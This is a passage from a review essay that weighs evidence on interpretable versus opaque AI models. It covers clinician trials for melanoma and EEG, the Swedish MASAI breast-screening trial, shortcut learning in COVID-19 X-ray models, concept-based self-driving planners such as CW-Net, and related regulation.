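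No group saw the model's scores without the matching recording, so the 24-point gain is E − U, and any accurate model might have produced most of it. The researchers had an opaque model for the same task, but no participants used it. The readable model was significantly more accurate than the opaque one at recognising the five named patterns, but its training had started from the opaque model's trained weights. The result is therefore better evidence that a final stage can be readable without losing accuracy than that developers can do without opaque models.

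Skin cancer studies have come closer to measuring what the explanation itself adds. In Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI looked for visible characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that indicate melanoma. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the characteristics behind it.

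*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with only the AI's diagnosis to help them, then diagnosed the same images at least two weeks later with explanations added. The researchers had changed the AI so that it could also learn from images without labelled characteristics. It now predicted the diagnosis and the characteristics through separate outputs, so the displayed characteristics no longer determined the diagnosis. The trial therefore tested explanations in dermatologists' own terms rather than a concept bottleneck.

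The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it assessed, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a saliency map. The table compares this trial's results with those of the other three trials.

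| Trial | Unaided | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG patterns | 47% | not tested | 71% |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The melanoma figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that people identified correctly. In trials that measured the two effects separately, showing people the prediction raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points, and adding the explanation raised it by less than 1 more point, which was not statistically significant.

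The 2025 melanoma trial is the exception, with a significant gain of 2.8 points from explanations (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues suggest that explanations helped more than in 2024 partly because the AI was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, rather than all of them as the earlier version had. This would fit the finding from the apartment experiments that too much detail can distract people.

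But the explanations always came second, on images that the dermatologists had already seen. Some of the gain could come from practice or memory, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a study in which clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, used the same fixed order, with as little as 24 hours between stages. Giving half the participants the explanations first, much as Barnett and colleagues did with AI support as a whole, would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of practice or memory.

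### Agreement, confidence and wrong advice

In the 2024 melanoma trial, explanations affected clinicians' confidence and trust more than how well they diagnosed. Explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 percent and their trust in the AI by about 18 percent. Agreement with the AI rose from 77.1 to 79.5 percent of cases overall, and from 63.0 to 67.9 percent when the AI was wrong. That last increase could be due to chance, but agreement in those cases should fall if explanations help clinicians notice the AI's mistakes.

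A trial can miss this danger if the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to agree would improve their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a useful safeguard. In ten cases, the researchers gave clinicians the AI's recommended insulin dose with scrambled reasons, without telling them that the reasons were scrambled. If clinicians respond to scrambled reasons as they do to real ones, the explanations are only reassuring them, not helping them judge the advice.

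Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also found more agreement without a clear gain in accuracy. They gave 104 people a concept bottleneck model that recognised playing cards and recommended moves in blackjack. One version was about 99 percent accurate. The other had learned from cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, which reduced its accuracy to about 81 percent. Some players saw only the recommended move, so the experiment could test whether seeing the concepts helped. But each of the eight groups had just 13 people, too few to detect a modest benefit.

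In a second experiment, Furby and colleagues asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose ten skin images with a concept bottleneck model that was right about seven of them. All 12 could see and change the concepts, so the experiment can't measure the value of the explanation, but it does show how such clinicians use one. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to concept scores, and only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. About half the changes looked like attempts to correct an error. The rest were repeated or partial adjustments, which suggests that the clinicians were unsure about a concept or were testing how the model would respond.

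Agreeing with the AI more often may sometimes help clinicians. In both melanoma trials, the AI scored higher on its own test images than the clinicians did with its explained advice, by 81 percent to 73.2 percent in 2024 and by 86.5 percent to 82.7 percent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the clinicians saw only some of those images. If it holds, they overruled correct diagnoses more often than they corrected wrong ones. An explanation could then raise their average accuracy by making them defer more, even if it also made the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

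## Breast screening AI judged by its results

Because explanations help doctors so unevenly, a hospital might judge the software only by whether patients do better when doctors use it. Researchers tested an opaque model this way in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. The trial's results are the best evidence for the view that tested performance matters more than readable reasoning.

### The Swedish trial

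*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of this trial, known as MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

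| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. The design should produce about that reduction. With two readers each, 100 examinations require 200 readings. If the software gives ten examinations the top score, those ten require 20 readings and the other 90 require one each, for a total of 110, or 45 percent fewer.

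The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did.

The rise in the share of cancers detected is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. The share is

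cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this is 6.4 / 7.95, or 80.5 percent. The totals were 7.95 per 1,000 with AI and 6.76 without, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Some women in the control group therefore probably still had undetected cancers. Finding such cancers early helps women if the cancers would have grown, but harms them through unnecessary treatment if the cancers would never have caused trouble. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, though the published results don't include deaths.

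Transpara also marks suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University explains in its account of the trial. It is a convolutional neural network, a common type of opaque image model, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The marks show the radiologist where to look, but not whether the network responded to the ragged edge of a mass or to something irrelevant nearby.

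The trial shows that radiologists can find more cancers, with less reading and no more false alarms, using software whose reasoning they cannot follow. It does not show that an opaque model is better than a readable one, because no group in the trial used a readable model. The result also does not extend to software that works alone, because a radiologist still read every examination.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

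In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the general case for judging medical AI by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Patients benefited because experience and trials had shown that the drugs worked.

London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have injured patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because theory suggested this would stop the cancer from coming back. A series of trials proved the theory wrong. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying. If medical theories are this unreliable, a doctor who checks a model's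 reasoning against them may reject a good model or accept a bad one.

London therefore wants regulators to approve a model only after it has been compared with current care, and only for the task on which it has proved accurate. He also wants them to keep auditing it after approval. He thinks a general preference for simpler models is dangerous because every loss of accuracy means missed diagnoses or needless tests.

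He also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. In his view, the model was correct about patients who receive standard care, and using it to decide who needs that care would have been the mistake. A readable model can even encourage this mistake, because a doctor may take a plausible term for a cause.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining the weaknesses of explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous testing on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. They warn against requiring AI to be explainable before it is used clinically.

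Later evidence mostly supports doubts about post-hoc explanations. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that such explanations remain unstable and often reflect the model's logic poorly. But these findings concern explanations added to opaque models, so they give no reason to prefer a well-tested opaque model to an equally well-tested interpretable one.

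### A new version of the software

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines two aims: models that keep working in new settings, and good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. The Swedish trial is strong evidence on both, but only for the software, women and equipment it covered.

The trial used Transpara 1.7, but clinics could get version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in these examinations, and another 200 had appeared before the next screening.

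The new version was better overall, giving the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the old one. But 11 cancers found at screening lost the top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Under the Swedish rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read those 11 examinations. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious reason for the changes.

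The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 examinations that had led to false alarms, up from 774. Whether this would cause more false alarms depends on what radiologists do with the scores, which old records cannot show. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so the effect of the update might differ on other manufacturers' machines.

None of this directly favours readable models, because a hospital would have to retest an updated readable model too, and testing revealed the changes in Transpara. A randomised trial takes years, while an update may take months, so hospitals have to rely on quicker tests with stored images. These tests are weaker evidence than the trial that originally justified using the software.

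### Chest X-ray models that recognised the source

Tests on stored images can be badly misleading. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that they had mostly learned shortcuts rather than signs of the disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

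The cause was the training data. The 408 images with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without it came from one American hospital, so the networks could use any consistent difference between the sources as a sign of the disease. They did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on images from Spain. Simpler models lost as much, and so did networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

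DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also showed that the edges of the image mattered. To test the effect of the letters, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predictions shifted accordingly, and by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

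Testing at another hospital exposed the problem here, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect, but it may not always do so. The patient's position on the image differed between people with and without COVID-19 in both collections, so a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The same could happen with sex, which the networks could recognise in both collections. A doctor already knows the patient's sex and how ill the patient looks. If the score reflects those facts, the doctor may mistake it for separate evidence from the lungs and count the same information twice.

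DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a condition of clinical use, the opposite of what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend. DeGrave's evidence supports using both external testing and explanations, since the external test showed that something was wrong and the saliency maps suggested what. It does not show that the model has to be inherently interpretable, because all the explanations were post hoc.

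Some shortcuts would not show up on a saliency map either. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in detecting COVID-19. These properties belong to the whole image, so a highlighted region would not reveal them. The researchers propose training separate models to detect such shortcuts.

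This objection applies much less to the Swedish trial. All the women were screened in the same programme, so a network that only recognised where an image came from would not have helped radiologists find more tumours. The lesson of the COVID-19 models applies to the many medical models that have passed only tests on stored images.

### One patient's score

In the Norwegian data, version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 11,963 examinations, and radiologists had found cancer in 642 of them, or 5.4 percent. There were 93 cancers among the 80,136 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist can use these figures to judge how much weight a score deserves on average, but she still has to decide about one woman, and she can't tell from them whether that woman's 10 is a false positive.

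Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer both London and Ghassemi. They argue that developers do not have to choose between testing AI and explaining it. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because software that advises on diagnoses may be more like an X-ray machine than like aspirin. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines, since operators need to understand how the machines can fail.

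Their reply works better for medical records than for images. If a model predicts a patient's risk from a medical record and an explanation singles out body mass index and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. Cinà and colleagues concede that a highlighted area of an image is harder to judge, because the doctor may see a kidney there while the network responds to something else. Post-hoc explanations are therefore least useful for images such as mammograms, where opaque networks are most common.

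Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations can help researchers reject an implausible model before a trial begins. That happened in the pneumonia project, where researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rules, before the planned trial could put anyone at risk.

### Breast imaging models built to be read

An interpretable breast imaging model could give radiologists reasons they can check. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one that judges a breast mass by its edge. A spiky edge suggests cancer, and a clear, smooth edge suggests a harmless lump.

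The model divides the image into a grid of 196 patches and compares each with 11 stored patches from training images, which show spiky, blurred or smooth edges. For each stored patch it averages the nine closest matches. It combines the results into one score for each type of edge, and computes the probability of cancer from those three scores alone:

y = 6 × spiky − 10 × blurred − 16 × smooth

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − 155)/100))

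Suppose a mass scores 10 for spiky, −4 for blurred and −12 for smooth. Then y is 60 + 40 + 192 = 292, and the probability is about 80 percent. A radiologist can look at the stored patches behind the "spiky" score and disagree with it. But she cannot follow how the network turned the image into numbers before comparing them, so the model is only partly readable, like a concept bottleneck model.

| Model or reader | Type of edge, AUC | Cancer, AUC |
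|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 |
| Opaque network | 0.947 | 0.87 |
| Radiologists | – | 0.91 |

The interpretable model matched the opaque one at classifying the edges of masses and was slightly worse at identifying cancer. With only 78 test images for edges and 75 for cancer, neither result means much. Barnett and colleagues suggest the opaque network may have inferred the patient's age from the density of the surrounding tissue. They left out masses whose edges were hidden, which made up 579 of the 1,136 images, so the model covers only part of a radiologist's work.

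Their first model compared patches in a similar way and was accurate on validation data. Because the design was readable, the researchers could see from the highlighted areas that the model relied on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the mass. To correct this, they had a radiologist mark the relevant details on 30 images and penalised the model for matching patches elsewhere. In the final model, 94 percent of the most strongly matching area lay within the mass, compared with 51 percent for the older design without this training.

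Even a perfect version of the model might change few decisions, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 percent chance of being cancer, whether the estimate is 5 percent or 95 percent. Barnett and colleagues hope that readable reasons will influence the decision where a probability alone would not, but they left testing with radiologists for future work.

Other researchers have tried to simplify an opaque model that already works. Mirai, a neural network, predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) suspected that it relied largely on differences between the left and right breasts. According to ecancer's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*, they kept the first part of Mirai and replaced the rest with a direct comparison of matching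 areas on the two sides. The simpler model predicted cancer nearly as well as Mirai, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that such differences were a key to how Mirai works. A radiologist can see which area differs most, but the features the model compares still come from an opaque network.

*Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a successor that replaces this first part with a larger network trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports. The successor learned by imitating Mirai's risk scores, so it could also have copied any shortcuts Mirai used to produce them.

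These models and the mammogram bottleneck model that Harmanani and colleagues tested make it plausible that breast imaging AI can be readable without losing much accuracy. The evidence for them is still far weaker than the evidence for Transpara, because it comes from stored images rather than a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. A hospital choosing today could reasonably choose Transpara, even though it is opaque.

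### What device rules require

Medical device rules in the United States and the European Union mainly require evidence that a product is safe and works as intended. They do not require an inherently interpretable model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared Transpara through its 510(k) process, in which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This usually does not require a randomised trial. Since 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for specified future changes, which the company can then make without a new application each time.

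American law does reward readability in one situation. Software that gives doctors recommendations can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A simple risk score based on a patient's record might qualify, but software that analyses medical images cannot, however readable it is. This exemption would therefore not help the developer of a model like IAIA-BL.

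In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, and an independent body must assess most diagnostic software. For AI devices that need such an assessment, the AI Act also requires that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and that a person can oversee and override the system. A developer could try to meet these requirements with clear instructions, stated error rates and post-hoc explanations. The AI Act's requirements were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed postponing them.

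Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, oppose making explainability a general legal requirement, because current methods often fail to meet the conditions that would justify one. Their objection is weaker against Rudin's milder proposal, which would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither American nor European device rules require that comparison.

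## A self-driving car whose planner reports its concepts

Researchers have tested the readable breast imaging models only on stored images, but a concept model for driving has already run on a real car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional describe the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. They took a neural network that could already drive and replaced its last step with one that works through named concepts.

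### How concepts enter a finished planner

The network is the car's planner, which decides where the car should go next. Other software first turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, including the objects around the car. The planner then scores 146 candidate paths. It combines each path i with the scene into a list of numbers, zᵢ, and turns that list into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving.

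CW-Net changes only the last step:

original planner: score of path i = R(zᵢ)

CW-Net: score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

R is the original scoring layer. C is a concept classifier that turns zᵢ into eight or ten concept scores, and R′ is a new scoring layer that receives only those scores. Training leaves the rest of the planner unchanged. It minimises the average of the error in the concepts and the error in reproducing the original planner's choice of path.

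The team trained two sets of concepts. The first, learned from 500,000 scenes, covers turning left or right, going straight, being stopped, moving slowly, being at an intersection, approaching a stopped vehicle and being within 3 metres of another vehicle. The second, learned from 3 million scenes, covers being stopped, moving slowly or fast, being at an intersection or in a passenger pickup zone, following another vehicle, and being close to a stop sign, traffic light, pedestrian or cyclist.

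Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations "causally faithful" because the concept scores are the only input to R′. The design also avoids Rudin's objection that an explanation may not match the model it explains. The network with the concepts drives the car, so any difference from the original planner changes the driving without making the explanation false.

CW-Net lies between inherent interpretability and post-hoc explanation. Like a concept bottleneck model, it computes its answer from concept scores. But the network that produces zᵢ was trained before the concepts were added, and R′ is a small neural network that a person cannot easily read. The team also built a purely post-hoc version, in which the original layer R still chooses the path and C only reports concepts alongside it.

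In simulation, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, differing by less than 1 percent on every measure. The original was competitive with leading entries in a public planning contest. It avoided collisions in more than 90 percent of cases when following a lane or slowing down from high speed, but in only 81 percent when starting from a standstill.

The concept scores were much less accurate than the driving. On average, C detected 77 percent of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23 percent of its detections were right. It recognised slow driving well but hardly recognised cyclists at all. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can still be informative, because it may reveal a distinction the planner failed to learn.

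Leakage is a likely reason that such poor concept scores can, surprisingly, reproduce good driving. If a lorry has stopped ahead, "approaching a stopped vehicle" is true of the scene whichever path the planner is considering. If C gave every path the same correct score, R′ could not use that score to choose braking over driving on. Because the concept labels describe scenes, the choice between paths probably depends on score differences that the concepts' names do not describe.

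### Three surprises on a test track

The team ran CW-Net in a car on a private track. A safety driver sat at the wheel with a display showing the planned path and the concept scores as percentages. When the car did something unexpected, which the researchers had not staged, they recorded what the driver thought before and after considering the scores, then changed the situation to test the explanation.

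The car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The display pointed instead to the concept "close to another vehicle". The driver steered farther away from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The concept's score fell and the car moved off, so the driver learned that the parked cars had probably been the cause. This test used the purely post-hoc version, in which the concept score could not affect the driving. The score still helped the driver, which is evidence in favour of post-hoc explanation.

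Elsewhere, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the planner's score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same spot with a similar rise in the score. This showed the driver that the cone was irrelevant. It also suggested, but did not prove, that the planner was treating the empty road as if a stopped vehicle were on it. A more direct test would be to hold the score down inside the planner and see whether the car drove on.

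In the most serious case discovered, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver noticed this over several tests and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the car's sensing software had detected the cyclist, but the team had not set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

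A test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have missed this fault. Engineers could also have found it by checking the planner's chosen paths or its list of inputs, so the example counts against relying on outward behaviour alone, but not against all testing of opaque models. The low score could have meant that the planner ignored cyclists or just that C had learned the concept badly, and only the later analysis showed which. The driver's caution was sensible in either case. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* notes that a driver who knows of such a fault can slow down or take over sooner.

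### What viewers learned from replays

The team then showed recordings of the three situations to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concept scores, 8 of the 9 and 27 of the 30 better understood why the car had behaved as it did. People whose understanding improved also tended to get better at predicting what the car would do if the situation changed.

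A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas and had a comparison group. Of the 99 people whose answers counted, 51 saw concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. The table shows how many standard deviations better the group with concept scores did.

| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking in? | +1.29 | +0.09 |
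| Why is it doing that? | +1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | +0.61 | −0.14 |

The gains for surprising events are large. Kenny and colleagues report no significant effect for ordinary events, but without the correction for the number of comparisons, the −0.51 would have a p-value of about 0.01 in groups of this size. Concept scores may therefore make ordinary driving, which is most driving, harder to understand.

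This study also does not directly test the claim about causes. For safety, a person drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concept scores had no influence on the driving that the viewers were trying to explain. The researchers picked moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track.

### A concept that goes along with braking and one that causes it

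A concept can be active every time a car brakes without contributing to the braking. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner computes its preference for stopping as

0.90 × "close to another vehicle" + 0.05 × "pickup zone"

and that both concepts score 0.9 beside a row of parked cars. The display shows 90 percent for each, and the preference for stopping is 0.855. Setting "pickup zone" to zero lowers it only to 0.81, while setting "close to another vehicle" to zero lowers it to 0.045. Both concepts accompany the stop, but only one is much of a cause.

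Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure this difference. They take similar situations with different concept labels, exchange parts of the concept layer between them and record how far the model's output moves. They then calculate

share = effect of the concepts that are present / effect of all concepts

Julie Shah is a senior author of the CW-Net paper and an author of this one. The researchers tested CW-Net on a simulation of one aircraft following another and on a car-racing game. They also tested Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model on the CUB bird photographs. Their own design, CCW-Net, also wraps finished networks.

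| Task | Earlier model's share | CCW-Net's share | Earlier model's action error | CCW-Net's action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50.0% | 94.5% | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Car racing | 33.1% | 89.8% | 0.0015 | 0.0419 |
| Birds | 41.6% | 91.3% | – | – |

At any moment, two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three racing concepts are present. CW-Net's shares of 50 and 33 percent are therefore what one would expect if every concept, present or absent, had the same influence. CW-Net identified the concepts correctly at least 90 percent of the time, so accurate concept scores did not mean that the named concepts determined the action.

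This weakens a claim in Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), that whenever the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. The concept layer as a whole determines CW-Net's choice, but the concept with the highest score on the display was not necessarily responsible. Rountree and colleagues did not test Motional's planner, so its share could be better or worse.

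A share of 100 percent is not always the right goal either, because the absence of a concept can be a good reason to act. For example, a car can keep moving when its score for "close to pedestrian" is low.

CCW-Net represents each concept by a vector that shrinks towards zero when the concept is absent. On the two control tasks, training also penalises the model if absent concepts affect the output, if the present concepts cannot reproduce the correct action by themselves, or if the separate contributions do not add up to the total. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, since the aircraft share was already 88.1 percent without these penalties.

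The loss in performance was small for the aircraft but not for the racing car, where CCW-Net's error was about 28 times CW-Net's, although both models completed the task. The method is also sensitive to incorrect labels. In one aircraft test, adding errors to 10 percent of the labels cut the share from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, but concept accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so an engineer who checked only concept accuracy would have missed the drop.

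### Predicting driving from descriptions of the road

Other researchers have built concepts into a driving model from the start. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) predicted the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead from recordings of real drives. They used a language model and existing captions to write 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". The network CLIP scores how well each description matches each video frame, and a second network uses the sequence of scores to predict the steering angle and distance.

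The table compares average errors on Comma2k19, which is mostly motorway driving, and nuScenes, which is city driving. The first three models are opaque.

| Model | Comma steering angle | Comma distance, metres | nuScenes steering angle | nuScenes distance, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with Longformer | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Vision transformer with Longformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
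| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| All 643 concepts with Longformer | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 random concepts with Longformer | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

With all 643 concepts, the model beat the ResNet that used the same sequence network on three of the four measures, but it lost to GapFormer on all four. With 100 concepts drawn at random, it beat GapFormer on three. This second result looks better than it should, because the researchers tried several numbers of concepts and 100 was among the best. The errors also vary so much between models that some of the networks may have trained badly.

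The prediction doesn't depend on the concepts alone, because the second network also receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead. Recent measurements are strong predictors of the next one, so the network could predict the distance well while making little use of the concepts. Comparing it with a model that receives only the measurements would show how much the concepts add.

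Echterhoff and colleagues also asked people to check the three main concepts for 50 short videos from each dataset. They marked all three correct in 23 percent of individual judgements for nuScenes and 19 percent for Comma2k19. A driver shown these three concepts would usually see at least one wrong description.

### A pedestrian detector built around prototypes

A planner cannot avoid a pedestrian whom the car has not detected. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, therefore made the detector more readable. It represents each part of the image by 256 numbers and measures their distance, d, from four learned prototypes, which are reference points for what the centre of a pedestrian looks like to the network. It converts each distance into a similarity:

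similarity = ln((d + 1) / (d + 0.0001))

A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The detector reports a pedestrian if the weighted similarities are high enough. An engineer can trace a missed pedestrian to a representation that was too far from the prototypes, but cannot follow how the network computed the 256 numbers.

On a standard set of street photographs, the detector had an average miss rate of 13.8 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for a simplified opaque detector of similar design. The prototypes therefore did not raise the miss rate in a like-for-like comparison, but the full version of the opaque detector did better, at 11.0 percent.

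Feifel and colleagues were mainly interested in the safety case. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers to break each broad requirement into detailed ones and trace those to the code. This is hard for a neural network because most of its behaviour depends on learned parameters rather than lines of code. Prototypes allowed the researchers to trace six detailed requirements to particular parameters and pieces of code.

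However, the researchers' broad requirement was only that the detector's internal representation be interpretable, and it set no limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss. They say a convincing safety argument would also need test cases with measurable results. Interpretability helped them organise their evidence, but the most important evidence would have to come from those tests.

The prototypes were also less readable than they had seemed. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel shows the five pedestrians closest to each prototype in a similar detector and acknowledges that the prototypes are hard to tell apart. A person could therefore see that a pedestrian resembled prototype 3 without knowing what prototype 3 represented.

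Feifel then replaced the prototypes with four named body parts: head, torso, arm and leg. On computer-generated street scenes, this detector was about as accurate as an opaque one that had also learned to mark body parts. With a limit of one detection of a non-existent pedestrian per ten images, the concept-based detector missed 2.06 percent of clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground, and the opaque detector missed 2.26 percent. With a limit of one false detection of any kind per image, the concept-based detector missed 1.92 percent and the opaque detector 1.73 percent.

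### Finding and silencing features in a finished network

A developer with a working end-to-end model, which goes from camera images to a driving path in one network, may not want to rebuild it around concepts. A sparse autoencoder offers another way in. The individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of features:

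x ≈ Dz

Here x is the list of numbers inside the driving model, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and D contains what each feature contributes to x. Training requires most entries of z to be zero, so that only some features explain any one scene. This is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so people try to name them afterwards by looking at the scenes in which each is most active.

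In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two end-to-end models. Some features responded to a car ahead, and one responded to yellow markings at left turns. The analysis also revealed questionable behavior. In one model, a "car ahead" feature influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. In the other, removing the rear camera's images changed nothing, so the model had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

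The researchers then tried to repair the model by setting three features to zero without retraining it. One feature lowered several of the model's scores for candidate paths, and the other two were closely correlated with the first. The table gives the results on a benchmark of recorded drives, where higher is better.

| Measure | Original model | With autoencoder | Three features silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
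| Overall driving score | 0.524 | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions it would cause | – | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | – | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | – | 0.638 | 0.538 |

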